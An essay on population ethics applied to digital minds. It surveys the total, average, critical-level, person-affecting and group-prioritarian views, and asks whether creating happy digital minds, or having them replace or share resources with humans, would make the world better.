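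A society could take two similar steps with digital minds. It could create a great many minds with modest lives, harming nobody, and then decide that it would be fairer to divide its resources equally. Each decision might look like an improvement, although few people would have chosen the final result at the start.

To resist the argument, we have to reject one of its three steps. The average, critical-level and variable-value views can all reject the first. On the average view, for instance, A+ is far worse than A. But everyone in A+ would prefer it to A out of self-interest, since the original people gain and the newcomers would rather live at welfare level 1 than not at all. Huemer argues that ignoring the newcomers doesn't help, because the original people are still better off. The second step is even harder to reject, since rejecting it would require equality to be bad.

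That leaves transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have denied it. The standard reply is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and eventually end up with what they started with and less money. Rachels questions whether it is always rational to choose the better of two options, but Huemer thinks that Rachels and others who doubt this give no reason independent of the case against transitivity.

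Parfit's preferred solution was to say that losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, makes the world worse however much the people affected gain in other ways. But Haydn's music is only slightly worse than Mozart's, and other composers' music is only slightly worse than Haydn's. If no amount of Haydn could make up for losing Mozart, a small difference in quality would outweigh any difference in quantity. Parfit admitted that the view sometimes seemed crazy to him.

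### Insects, microbes and AI systems

The arithmetic in Parfit's example of humans with poor lives also applies to other species. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo 2023) compares a small population of humans with a very large population of ants. Each ant has much less welfare than a human, if it has any. But if there were enough ants, and their lives were good overall, they would have more welfare in total. Utilitarianism then implies that we should create the ants instead of the humans, other things being equal.

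This is less disturbing than Parfit's case in that an ant at 0.001 may be doing about as well as an ant can, whereas the people in Parfit's large population live much worse than people could. But it is more disturbing in that the better world might contain no one who could read a book or love anybody.

Sebo then turns to beings that probably have no experiences. Nematodes, tiny worms with around 300 neurons each, are very unlikely to be sentient, but there are a great many of them. He thinks it would be rash to assign exactly zero probability of sentience to nematodes, microbes or current AI systems. A utilitarian who multiplies welfare by probability then has to take huge populations seriously even when sentience is improbable. Suppose there are a trillion simple programs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of sentience and a welfare of 0.01 if sentient. Their total expected welfare is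 10,000, the same as for the million faint minds. Sebo calls this "Pascal's bugging", after Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a mugger promises rewards so enormous that even a tiny chance of getting them seems to justify handing over your money.

Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept these conclusions in theory, though they may avoid some of them in practice. We know far more about how to give good lives to humans than to insects. Many insects die soon after hatching, so their lives may be bad overall. Humanity's survival may also determine how many happy beings there can ever be, which gives utilitarians a reason to look after humans first. Some of these replies are weaker when applied to AI systems. Like Bostrom, Sebo expects that artificial minds could far outnumber biological ones if people settle space, and he thinks their lives could be better. Designers could also avoid the early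 deaths that make insect welfare so doubtful.

Sebo also observes that the size of human minds isn't special. A planet of humans would look like the Repugnant Conclusion to a few giant minds, and we would look like utility monsters to a multitude of tiny ones. This is a good reason not to treat a human-sized life as the standard, but it doesn't show which size is best.

The rival views also have implausible implications about insects. On the critical-level view with c at 0.1, every contented ant makes the world worse, so a forest full of them would be a moral disaster. The average view gives us a reason to get rid of happy insects, because their absence would raise average welfare.

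### What the alternatives cost

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion when we compare two whole populations, but it often has strange implications for adding people. Suppose that, after costless creation, 100 humans live at 1 and 1,000 digital minds live at 100. The average is 91. If the humans now have 100 children, also at 1, the average falls to 83.5. The children therefore make the world worse on the average view, though their lives are as good as their parents' and nobody else is affected. Adding ten minds in agony at −100 instead would lower the average only to about 89.3, so on this view it would be better to add the ten tormented minds than the hundred happy children.

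Arrhenius gave the name Sadistic Conclusion to this sort of result, in which it can be better to add people with lives worse than nothing than to add people with lives worth living. The variable-value view implies it in the same example, with a value of about 46,967 if the tormented minds are added and 45,545 if the children are. The average view also implies that adding people at −90 improves a world where everyone is at −100.

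The average view also faces the Egyptology objection. Parfit objected that if we average over everyone who ever lives, research on ancient Egypt becomes relevant to whether we should have children. The same goes for remote civilisations. Suppose a million beings we will never meet live at 200 in a distant galaxy. If we count them, creating the 1,000 digital minds with no loss to anyone else would lower the average from about 199.98 to 199.88, so the average view would imply that we shouldn't create the digital minds. Without the aliens, the view strongly favoured creating the digital minds. Variable-value views face the same objection, but the total and critical-level views don't, because they are separable.

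The average view does not even avoid the Repugnant Conclusion reliably. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues report in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* that the same problem arises when we add lives to a population that we can't affect. Suppose the past contained a million creatures with welfare of −1. If we add 1,000 minds at 100, the overall average is about −0.9. If we instead add a billion minds at 0.01, the average is slightly above zero, so the average view prefers the billion lives barely worth living to the 1,000 excellent ones. A past with negative average welfare isn't far-fetched, given how much suffering animals may already have endured.

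Critical-level views have a different problem. With the critical level c at 0.1, each mind at 0.01 counts as a loss of 0.09, so 1.2 million of them count as a loss of 108,000. A population of 1,000 minds at −100 counts as a loss of only 100,100. On this view, then, 1.2 million slightly happy minds are worse than 1,000 minds in agony. Huemer calls this the Strong Sadistic Conclusion and finds it much less plausible than the Repugnant Conclusion. His judgment is hard to reject, since none of the 1.2 million would have any reason to regret being alive.

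A defender could lower c, but this only changes the numbers. If c were 0.02, each faint mind would count as a loss of 0.01, and about ten million of them would outweigh the same misery. A large enough population of lives just above 0.02 would also be better than any smaller population of excellent lives, which is hardly less repugnant than before.

Parfit (2016) distinguishes two forms of the view. On the negative form, lives worth living but below the critical level make the world worse, as in the formula above. Parfit accepts that this has the sadistic implication but thinks the name unfair, since people who hold the view would regret the existence of such lives. On the neutral form, these lives make the world neither better nor worse. This leads to what he calls the Callous Conclusion, that if people's lives will fall in this range anyway, it is no worse if those lives are barely worth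 living than if they are nearly good. John Broome argues against this kind of neutrality and holds that critical-level theorists should count lives below the level as losses.

Hurka and Ng's views were meant to combine the strengths of the total and average views, but they have the average view's weaknesses once populations are large. This may be unavoidable. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* proves that, within a broad class of such views, any view that meets a fairly mild condition on limits and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

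### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, proved that no formula avoids these drawbacks, at least among welfarist views, which rank outcomes only by the welfare levels in them. He starts with three conditions that look hard to deny.

- **Dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
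- **Addition:** if it is bad to add some people who would be worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add more people at an even lower level.
- **Minimal non-extreme priority:** for some number n, adding n people with excellent lives and one person slightly below zero is at least as good as adding the same number of people with lives barely worth living.

Arrhenius shows that any welfarist view that meets all three conditions implies the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion or the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. The Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion is that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

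A proof can go roughly as follows. Suppose a view avoids all three conclusions. Then there is some population of excellent lives such that no population of barely good lives is better. Adding enough barely good lives to that population must make the world worse. Otherwise we could add them, even out everyone's welfare as in the mere addition argument, and arrive at the Repugnant Conclusion.

The addition condition implies that larger groups with even lower welfare are at least as bad. Since the view avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, adding a slightly miserable person can't be better than adding one of these groups. But the priority condition implies that enough excellent lives make up for one slightly miserable person. Together, these comparisons imply that one huge population of barely good lives is at least as good as another of the same size in which everyone is better off. Dominance rules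 this out, so no such view can exist.

*Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, a chapter by Arrhenius, Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears, says that such theorems appear to show that our considered moral beliefs are inconsistent. If so, at least one of them is false, but we can't work out which from the theorems alone.

Some people willingly give up one of the conditions. Simon Knutsson objects that most of Arrhenius's theorems assume that making happy people happier can compensate for somebody else's misery. He thinks such trades would be immoral, so he sees no reason to want a theory that allows them. In the version above, this means rejecting the priority condition. His response is consistent, but it is hard to accept for anybody who thinks a billion wonderful lives could be worth one life that is very slightly bad.

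### The 2021 statement and its critics

In 2021, Zuber and 28 other philosophers, economists and demographers published a joint statement on the Repugnant Conclusion. They agree that a view can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that its other features matter and may prove decisive. They also agree that the fact that many plausible principles imply the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. They do not endorse the Repugnant Conclusion or the total view.

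They agree on this for different reasons. Some share Huemer's doubts about our intuitions, and some read the impossibility theorems as arguments for the conclusion. Others doubt that "a life barely worth living" has a clear meaning. They also point out that late in his career Parfit called his earlier reasoning a mistake, because we can't reject strong arguments merely by saying that their conclusions are implausible.

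Some readers objected to the joint-statement format. When Spears (2021) announced the statement on an online forum, in *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for…*, one commenter agreed with every claim in it but thought that philosophers should publish arguments rather than petitions. Another saw it as an appeal to authority and social pressure. Critics also noted that nobody had surveyed the field, so thirty equally prominent people might hold the opposite view. Defenders replied that Parfit's influence and the name "Repugnant Conclusion" had led the field to treat one intuition as settled. Spears added that joint statements are common in other disciplines and that this one takes a substantive position.

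The critics are right that 29 signatures don't make a claim true, but the statement's main claim is modest, and Arrhenius's theorem supports it. If every welfarist view has some implication that most people find hard to accept, it seems arbitrary to disqualify a view for one such implication but not for others. By the same reasoning, it would be arbitrary to reject a rival view automatically for implying the Sadistic Conclusion. The statement hasn't ended the argument. *The Repugnant Conclusion* (Arrhenius and Andersson 2022) still holds that the conclusion appears unacceptable and that it is a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters when other things are equal.

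Zuber and colleagues also suggest that the Repugnant Conclusion may never arise in practice, because the enormous population it requires may be impossible. This is more reassuring for human beings, who are expensive to raise and need living space, than for digital minds. Suppose that a data centre could run either one mind at welfare 100 or a larger number of minds at welfare 0.01 each. The total view would favour the larger group if the same hardware could run more than 10,000 of them. Nobody knows whether minds that small and simple could have any welfare, so it is unclear whether the total view would ever recommend building them.

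## Person-affecting views: why creating a happy mind may benefit no one

Impersonal views start from the welfare in an outcome and differ over how to add it up. People who hold person-affecting views object that we care about happiness because we care about the people who are happy, so an outcome is better only, or mainly, by being better for someone. In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Parfit contrasts the principle "We ought to increase happiness" with the principle "It is better to do what affects people for the better." A company that starts up a thousand happy digital minds has increased happiness, but it is much less clear whether it has affected anyone for the better, since none of those minds existed before.

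### Narveson's argument

To defend his distinction between making people happy and making happy people, Narveson first set aside a child's effects on others. If a couple knew that their son would bring peace to the world, that would be a good reason to have him, but Narveson asked whether the son's own happiness is also a reason. On his reading of utilitarianism, every duty concerns someone whose happiness our action would raise or lower, and being born does neither for the son. He may be happy, but he is neither happier nor less happy than he would otherwise have been, because he would not otherwise have existed.

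Narveson imagines a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise. The rise will come from a city of very happy Martians becoming part of Fervia. The average will go up, but no Fervian who heard the announcement will be any happier. Costless creation also raises the average while each of the 100 humans still lives at 1, so the higher average is not an improvement for any of them.

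The Fervia example is weaker than it looks, because the Martians were already happy before Fervia acquired them. The annexation creates no happiness, whereas creating a happy digital mind does. The example shows that an average can rise without benefiting anyone, but not that new happiness is worthless. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart said he preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings, but wouldn't know how to argue with somebody who disagreed. Narveson replied that there was nothing to argue about, because the size of a population is a matter of taste.

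His better argument is about duty. We have to keep our promises, but nobody thinks we therefore have to make as many promises as possible. Likewise, if we have a duty to make everyone as happy as we can, we break it only by leaving someone less happy than we could have made them. If a lab never runs a digital mind, it hasn't done this to that mind, because the mind never existed.

In *Population and Having Children Now*, Narveson concedes that it is normally a good thing that people with good lives exist, and that this is a reason, as far as it goes, to bring them into existence. But he denies that creating them benefits them. He thinks their lives matter to the rest of us because we are benevolent, or fond of our children, or because most people are useful to others. In his view, couples may choose whether to have children, so long as the children have decent prospects and the parents don't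 impose serious burdens on anyone else.

### Whose welfare counts

Even if all welfare has to be somebody's, we need to know whose welfare to count. Philosophers have given three main answers.

Presentists count only the people alive when we make a choice. This view is simple, but it implies that there is nothing wrong with leaving broken glass that will cut a child not yet born, or with setting up a painful environment for a digital mind scheduled to run.

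Necessitarians count only those who will exist whatever we choose, including the child and the scheduled mind. But large policies change who is born, so a necessitarian choosing between two such policies must ignore nearly all their effects on the distant future.

Actualists count the welfare of everyone who exists in the outcome we actually bring about, so a new mind's welfare counts only if the lab creates it. This is a problem because we can't know whose welfare counts until we have chosen. Suppose the mind would be in constant pain. If the lab doesn't create it, its pain never counts, so creating it would have been permissible. If the lab does create it, the pain counts and the lab has done wrong. *The Morality of Causing People to Exist* describes a similar problem for anyone who counts future people but not merely possible ones. Someone decides to have a child, realises that the child's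 life would be bad, and decides against it. The child's interests then no longer count, so she is again free to decide to have it, and the cycle could repeat forever.

We might instead compare each pair of outcomes by looking only at the people who exist in both, a rule that Broome calls the constituency principle. This rule also fails once there are three options.

| Option | The 100 humans | The new digital mind |
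|---|---|---|
| A | 1 each | Never created |
| B | 1 each | 100 |
| C | 1.1 each | 50 |

Only the humans exist in both A and B, and they do equally well in each, so A and B are equally good. C is better than A because the humans gain. But the mind exists in both B and C, so its welfare counts in that comparison. It does 50 units better in B, while the humans together do only 10 units worse, so B is better than C. So C is better than A, which is as good as B, which is better than C.

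### Strong and weak versions

On a strong person-affecting view, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. If existing can't be better for a mind than never existing, then creating happy minds without affecting anyone else is no improvement, whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. Strong views also face the non-identity problem, since depleting the world's resources may be worse for nobody if it changes who is later born.

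On a weak view, being better for someone is one consideration among several. Such a view can condemn depletion because later lives go badly, even though depletion leaves no one worse off. But anyone who counts the quality of those lives for its own sake will find it hard to give no weight to 1,000 excellent digital lives. How far the view protects living humans then depends on how much more weight it gives to their losses than to the good in new lives. To protect them in costly creation, it would have to count each unit lost by an existing person more than 2,000 times as much as a unit in a new life.

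The most thorough strong view comes from Bader, in *Person-affecting utilitarianism*. He borrows Jonathan Bennett's complaint that some utilitarians regret not only that some people lack happiness, but also the absence of happiness that no existing person lacks. Bader argues that if we want happiness to exist because it makes the world better, we treat people as containers for something else we value. Parfit himself compared the Repugnant Conclusion to finding the most milk in a heap of bottles that each hold one drop. Bader adds that critical-level theorists also treat people as containers, but as bottles that leak a little, so they prefer to use fewer.

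Bader concludes that we should rank outcomes entirely by what is good for people. On his view, we can still add up gains and losses across different people and be impartial about who they are. If two populations are the same size, the one with more total welfare is better, even if they have no members in common. So Bader can say that depletion is worse if it leads to the same number of people with poorer lives. He thinks populations of different sizes aren't comparable, because comparing them would mean comparing someone's life with that person's never having existed.

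### Can existing be better for someone than never existing?

80,000 Hours' *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism*, an interview with the Oxford philosopher, introduces the puzzle by asking whether the First World War was good for you. Without it, you would almost certainly never have been born. If you have a good life, you might say yes. But it is odd to say that the war made you better off, because without it you wouldn't have existed to be worse off.

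Comparativism is the view that existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing. *The Worseness of Nonexistence* lists R. M. Hare and M. A. Roberts among its supporters. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz recognise in *Better to be than not to be?* that comparativism changes what follows from the person-affecting idea. If existence can be a benefit, each of the 1,000 minds in costless creation gains enormously, and even a strong person-affecting view can count the result as an improvement. A person-affecting view that added up all such benefits would be a version of the total view.

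Bader gives two arguments against comparativism. The first is that "better for" compares two lives a person could have, but comparing existing with never existing involves only one life. The second is that a life is good or bad because of what it contains, such as pleasure or friendship. A life that nobody lives contains nothing, so it cannot rank above or below another life, or even at zero. Other critics argue that if existing were better for me, never existing would have been worse for me, which seems absurd because I would not have been there for anything to be worse for me.

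Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply to the charge of absurdity with a theory on which the better outcome for a person is the one we ought to prefer for that person's sake. If a happy digital mind exists, its friends can be glad for its sake that somebody made it. It doesn't follow that never making it would have been worse for the mind, because then there would have been no one for whose sake to regret it. Bader thinks this limited comparativism can't support the total view, since the comparison should hold whichever outcome comes about. It also has the strange result that the lab would do the mind some good by creating it but would deprive nobody of that good by not creating it.

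Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, object that the metaphysical argument against comparativism would also imply that no outcome is ever better than another for anyone. Suppose Ann exists in two possible outcomes and has toothache in only one of them. In a third, she was never born. If a comparison can be true only when it would remain true whatever happened, then the claim that avoiding toothache is better for Ann would have to be true in the third outcome too, and it can't be, because Ann doesn't exist there. So avoiding toothache would not be better for her. An opponent of comparativism could require the comparison to hold only in the two outcomes being compared, but would then need to explain why the requirement stops there. Greaves and Cusbert also suggest that "better for" may not express a three-way relation between a person and two outcomes, in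 which case the person's absence is less of an obstacle to comparativism.

Comparativists disagree about why existence can be better for someone than non-existence. Johansson (2010), in *Being and Betterness*, agrees with Roberts and Nils Holtug that it can be, but thinks both defend the claim badly. Ingmar Persson holds that people who never exist are merely possible beings, and that non-existence is worse for them than a good life. Bykvist, in *Persson's merely possible persons*, finds Persson's argument for this invalid as it stands and doubts the premises needed to repair it.

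*Introduction*, an essay on utilitarianism and interests, takes a middle position: creating someone can't be better for them, but it can be good for them. This sounds more natural than saying that the unborn are badly off. Bader objects that a reason to choose one option over another has to come from its being better, and "good for" isn't comparative. But it is not obvious that we need to know how things would have gone for something otherwise when we choose whether to make it. If I know that a mind would love its life, that seems like at least some reason to make it.

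This dispute matters less than philosophers sometimes suggest. Greaves and Cusbert have a good reply to one argument, but that doesn't prove that existence is a benefit. Even if Bader is right that it isn't, one can still think that a world with happy digital minds is better than one without them, as the later Narveson seems to. To rule that out, Bader also needs his claim that things are good only by being good for people, which rests mainly on the intuition about containers.

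### Broome's argument against neutrality

Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, shares Narveson's instinct and calls it the intuition of neutrality. According to this intuition, adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse if their welfare falls within a wide range. Lives of misery fall outside the range, and perhaps superb lives do too. Broome doesn't think scarce resources explain the intuition, because existing people also use resources and we go to great trouble to keep them alive.

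He argues that we have to give up the intuition. Suppose we can create no one, create a mind at welfare 50, or create the same mind at welfare 100. If "neutral" means "exactly as good", then creating the mind at 50 is exactly as good as creating no one, and so is creating it at 100. The two ways of creating it must therefore be equally good. But creating it at 100 is better, because the mind would be much better off and nobody else would be affected. On this reading there can be at most one neutral level, which takes us back to something like a critical-level view.

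A defender can reply that two options may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good. Broome's example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between looking after his mother and leaving to fight for France. Plausibly, neither choice was better. Slightly better army food would have made enlisting a little more attractive without settling the matter, so the options weren't equally good. Similarly, creating the mind at 50 and creating it at 100 could both be incomparable with creating no one, even though 100 is better than 50.

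This avoids the contradiction, but Broome thinks it makes neutrality "greedy", meaning that it can cancel out good and bad effects elsewhere. His argument applies directly to outcome C below, in which creating a mind makes others worse off.

| Outcome | The 100 humans | The 1,000 digital minds | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 each | Never created | 100 |
| B | 1 each | 0.1 each | 200 |
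| C | 0.5 each | 100 each | 100,050 |

If lives at 0.1 are in the neutral range, B is no worse than A. B and C contain the same individuals, so we can compare them without deciding anything about creation. C has a far higher total, and its worst-off individuals are at 0.5 rather than 0.1, so nearly everyone should agree that C is better than B. But then C can't be worse than A, because B, being worse than C, would also be worse than A.

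So creating the minds and halving the humans' welfare is not worse than leaving the humans alone. But the loss is bad and adding the minds is supposed to be neutral, so the combination should be bad overall. Broome notes that we ordinarily think even a small loss to a couple is a sufficient reason for them not to have a child. Treating the outcomes as incomparable can't support this judgement, although the judgement was part of what made neutrality attractive.

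Greedy neutrality can also cancel out benefits. Suppose that creating 1,000 minds at welfare 0.1 would double every human's welfare, from 1 to 2. This looks like an improvement for everybody concerned. Creating the minds at 100 and leaving humans at 1 would be better still. But if lives at 100 are also in the neutral range, this second plan is no better than creating nobody. The first plan is worse than the second, so it can't be better than creating nobody either.

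The larger the difference in population, the greater the harms and benefits this greedy neutrality can cancel out. Broome's main example is global warming, which will kill huge numbers of people and also change how many are ever born. If that change in numbers is large and neutral in this sense, he thinks we would have to conclude that global warming is probably not bad. Digital populations could vary far more than human ones. Nearly any decision about electricity or computer chips could affect how many digital minds there will be, which would make it hard to call any such decision good or bad.

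Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, thinks that the intuition survives if we interpret it correctly. He treats two outcomes as incomparable when we may reasonably prefer either. Greediness is then less surprising. If one person may reasonably care enough about the new minds to accept the humans' loss, and another may reasonably refuse, then creating the minds despite that loss is "not worse" only in the sense that nobody has to prefer the alternative. This defends the logic well, but it will disappoint people who hoped neutrality would give them a reason to protect the humans. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, objects that a difference in how many people exist isn't enough by itself to make two populations incommensurable.

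### Gloor's proposal to do without an overall ranking

Broome leaves open one way to defend neutrality. Perhaps a couple would make the world better by having a child but have no responsibility to do so. Neutrality would then be a claim about what the couple is responsible for, rather than about which outcome is better, and his argument wouldn't apply to it.

Lukas Gloor goes further and proposes doing population ethics without an objective ranking of outcomes. Following the philosopher Johann Frick, he holds that things have value only because they matter to someone's interests or goals. We can ask what people want when we know who will exist, but when we are deciding whom to create, how many goals there are and what they are depend on our choice. Existing people have one perspective on this choice and possible people have another, and Gloor thinks there is no neutral standpoint from which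 to combine them.

He separates a minimal morality, which means not being a jerk, from the ambitious project of doing the most altruistic thing. Minimal morality applies to everyone. The ambitious project has several legitimate versions, much as a sprinter and a marathon runner can both be ideally fit. One altruist might devote herself to existing people, another to creating happy lives, and a third to preventing unhappy ones. None of them is making a mistake, but they must all respect other people's goals.

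Gloor imagines a court hearing where possible beings can make complaints and appeals. Any decent creator has to answer complaints, such as that a being regrets being born, or that its creator could easily have given it better circumstances. A mind destined for constant misery has a complaint even if its designer made it prefer existing, which matters when designers can choose what a mind prefers. Possible beings can address appeals only to creators who already want to benefit them. A creator can't satisfy every appeal, because one possible being might ask for the best chance of a good life, while another would rather not exist than risk a bad one.

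The proposal avoids greedy neutrality because Gloor never claims that a new life has neutral value. He allows that individuals may have their own rankings and denies only that one ranking is correct for everyone. But this leaves some questions we badly want answered without an answer. If half of humanity wants to fill the galaxy with happy minds and the other half doesn't, minimal morality requires them to respect one another, but they share one galaxy and can't both get what they want. Gloor also admits that the limits of minimal morality are vague and that the non-identity problem remains awkward for him.

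### Verdicts on the four cases

The strong view in this table is necessitarianism without comparativism. The weak view gives some independent weight to new lives. Gloor does not discuss these cases, so the last column applies his principles to them.

| Case | Strong view | Bader's view | Weak view | Gloor's minimal morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costless creation | Neither better nor worse | Not comparable | Better | Permitted, not required |
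| Costly creation | Worse | Not comparable | Depends on the weights | Wrong unless enough of the humans agree |
| Replacement | Neither better nor worse | Not comparable | Better | Permitted unless it overrides the goals of the living |
| Sharing | Both groups count | The higher total is better | Both groups count | Both groups' goals matter |

A strong person-affecting view only partly supports people who dislike the idea of digital minds taking over from humanity. It opposes costly creation, where the humans lose and nobody gains. In replacement, however, the living lose nothing and everyone else is merely possible, so the view gives no reason to prefer the next 100 humans to digital minds.

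Bader's view helps them even less if the populations are the same size. Suppose only 100 digital minds, each at welfare 100, take the place of the next 100 humans. There are 200 lives either way, but total welfare is 10,100 with replacement and 200 without it. Bader ranks populations of equal size by total welfare, so replacement is better on this view.

The digital minds count once they exist, so the sharing case also affects the decision to create them. If the humans expect electricity to run short, creating 1,000 minds with strong claims to it will probably leave less for the humans later. On a strong person-affecting view, the humans may therefore have a reason not to create the minds, even though doing so takes nothing from them at first.

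### What would settle the dispute

No experiment on a digital mind could settle this dispute, even if it proved that the mind was conscious and delighted to be alive. Narveson and his opponents can agree about how well the mind's life is going and still disagree about whether that was a reason to create it. It would help to prove whether existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing, and to decide whether anything can be good without being better for somebody, as impersonal views hold. The second question matters more, because a proof that existence is no benefit would not refute impersonal views.

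Person-affecting theorists also need a version of their view that gives sensible answers when there are more than two options. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* (2024) argues that no such version exists, at least among views on which we may create happy people but need not. A narrow view permits a lab to create a mind with welfare 50 when it could have created a different mind with welfare 100, which seems wrong. A wide view requires the lab to choose the happier mind if it creates either. But suppose the lab decides about one mind at a time. It creates the mind at 50, which is permissible, and later declines to create the other, which also seems permissible. The outcome is the one a wide view forbids when the lab makes a single choice. A defender must either accept this or say that the earlier choice obliges the lab to create the second mind. Avoiding both conclusions without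 making neutrality greedy would remove most of the case against person-affecting views.

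## Views that value variety or protect groups

Impersonal views favour replacing the next generation of humans with happier digital minds, and strong person-affecting views give no reason against it. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, argues that someone can think this would be a loss without valuing anything besides welfare. He allows that replacing humanity might be wrong whatever the consequences, or that values other than welfare would disappear with us. But he wants an argument against replacement that also works for people who care only about welfare, because he thinks humanity could be in danger if they all believed replacement was obligatory.

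### Swapping humans one at a time

Hong imagines swapping one happy human for ten digital minds, each with 100 times the human's welfare, using no more resources. Suppose each swap is an improvement, and we repeat it until 1,000 digital minds at welfare 100 have replaced a population of 100 humans at welfare 1. By transitivity, the last population, with no humans in it, is the best.

Nearly every familiar view approves of each swap, including the total and average views. Prioritarianism gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off, but a typical version still approves. It takes the square root of each individual's welfare before adding, so each of the ten minds counts for 10, and the swap removes 1 and adds 100. Even a prioritarian who ignored all welfare above the human maximum would approve, because ten happy lives would still count for more than one. A critical-level view opposes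 the swap only if its critical level is above 111, and Hong points out that people who set it that high should welcome extinction.

Under strong person-affecting views, the swaps aren't improvements, but Hong also wants to be able to say that the world without humans is worse.

### Hong's group prioritarianism

Suppose we can either create a nature reserve where the last 100 polar bears would each enjoy 5 units of welfare a year, or destroy their habitat to build a shopping mall that would give 1,000 humans 1 unit each. The mall produces twice as much welfare, but many people would think it is the worse choice. The usual explanation is that biodiversity has value of its own. Hong suggests instead that groups have welfare, as individuals do, and that we should be fair to badly-off groups. He thinks this also explains why, when two candidates are equally qualified and equally well off, it might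 be better to hire the one from a marginalised group.

His formula for humans and digital minds is

Value = g(W_humans) + g(W_digital)

where W is a group's total welfare and g is a concave function, so each extra unit adds less value the more welfare the group already has. Suppose each 1% of resources would give humans 1 unit of welfare or digital minds 1,000 units. Hong works out the best division for a square root and a logarithm. The table adds the total view and a function more concave than either of his.

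| Function g | Humans' share | Humans' welfare | Digital minds' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| W (the total view) | 0% | 0 | 100,000 |
| √W | 0.1% | 0.1 | 99,900 |
| log W | 50% | 50 | 50,000 |
| −1/W | 97% | 97 | 3,100 |

With the square root, the humans' share shrinks as digital minds become more efficient. If they were 10,000 times as efficient as we are, humans would get 0.01%, which Hong notes is the split that Shulman and Bostrom suggest. With the logarithm, humans get half however efficient the digital minds are. The split therefore depends heavily on which function we choose, and our feelings about polar bears are far too vague to settle that choice.

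### Which groups count

The result also depends on how we sort individuals into groups. Hong's view becomes ordinary prioritarianism if each individual is a separate group, and it ranks outcomes as the total view does if everyone belongs to one group. Either way, it favours replacing humans. Hong has no full theory of groups, but he suggests that a division matters morally when it helps to explain large differences in welfare, as race and gender sometimes do. Super-beneficiaries clearly count as a group by this test, unlike people whose surnames begin with K. In harder cases, he relies on our judgements about who should get what. For example, a single person isn't a group, because nobody thinks that being a minority of one entitles someone to extra help.

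This is a reasonable method, but it weakens the argument for keeping humans. If we have to judge which shares are fair before we can define the groups, someone who doesn't already think that humans deserve a share has little reason to treat them as a group. The number of digital groups also matters, because with the logarithm every group gets an equal share. If emulations, virtual friends and eight other sorts of digital mind each counted as a group, humans would get one eleventh of the resources, instead of the half they would get if all digital minds formed one group.

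New groups cause another problem. Suppose a society with a total welfare of 1,000 starts to oppress its bald members very slightly, until they become a separate group. If each group's value is the square root of its total welfare, the society's value rises from about 32 to almost 45, although nobody has gained. Hong avoids this result by saying that populations with different groups aren't comparable, much as Bader does for populations of different sizes. He admits that the oppression then doesn't make the world worse either.

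On Hong's view, a world with only humans isn't comparable to one that also contains digital minds, so he can't say that creating digital minds is worse than not creating them, even when it makes the humans worse off. His view protects humans only after the digital minds exist.

Hong also counts the welfare that a group had in the past, so his view can support reparations. He accepts that we might have to study ancient Egypt before deciding whether to give a chocolate bar to an Egyptian or to someone else, and he thinks a theory is better for being sensitive to history. But unlike humans, digital minds have no past welfare to count. In the square-root example, if past humans had enjoyed as little as 0.1 units of welfare between them, the best division would leave nothing for future humans. Human history may be too small to matter in Hong's example, which divides the resources of the whole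 universe, but it would matter a great deal if we were dividing one city's electricity.

Hong's own hardest case has two groups: the Few, a handful of extremely well-off royals, and the Masses, a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. We can either double the welfare of everyone in the Masses or create one more royal, whose life would be just okay. Because the Masses have more welfare in total, a sufficiently concave function ranks creating the royal higher. The logarithm isn't concave enough for that, but it has a similar implication. Suppose the Few have 100 units of welfare in total, and the Masses are a trillion people at 0.01 each. The logarithm then ranks adding one royal at welfare 1 above raising the Masses' welfare by 0.5%, a gain of 50 million units.

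Hong has two replies. We could measure each group's welfare with Hurka's variable-value formula instead of adding it up, so that a group would not count as well off just because it was huge. Or we could accept the result, because he thinks human survival requires an awkward compromise. Always favouring the Masses, he says, might require us to give everything to insects, and always favouring the Few would require us to give everything to super-beneficiaries.

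### The problem of identical copies

Even where Hong's view protects humans, it doesn't favor variety among digital minds. It adds up welfare within each group, so the digital share should go to the most efficient design, copied as many times as possible. Hong mentions that Hurka opened his paper on variable value by quoting Thomas Aquinas, who wrote that an angel is better than a stone, but that it doesn't follow that two angels are better than an angel and a stone.

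In a Forethought draft from April 2026, William MacAskill tries to turn this idea into a formula, using a view he developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. He compares two worlds, Variety and Homogeneity. In Variety, a vast number of people have excellent lives that are all very different, some slightly better than others. Homogeneity has the same number of people, each an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but nearly all the standard views imply that it is not.

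These views rank Homogeneity above Variety because they accept two principles. Pareto holds that one world is better than another if both contain the same individuals and it is better for some of them and worse for none. Anonymity holds that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of individuals at each welfare level. If everyone in Variety were raised to the level of the best-off person, without their lives becoming any more alike, the resulting world would be better than Variety by Pareto. It would also have the same welfare levels as Homogeneity, so by Anonymity those two worlds would be equally good. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

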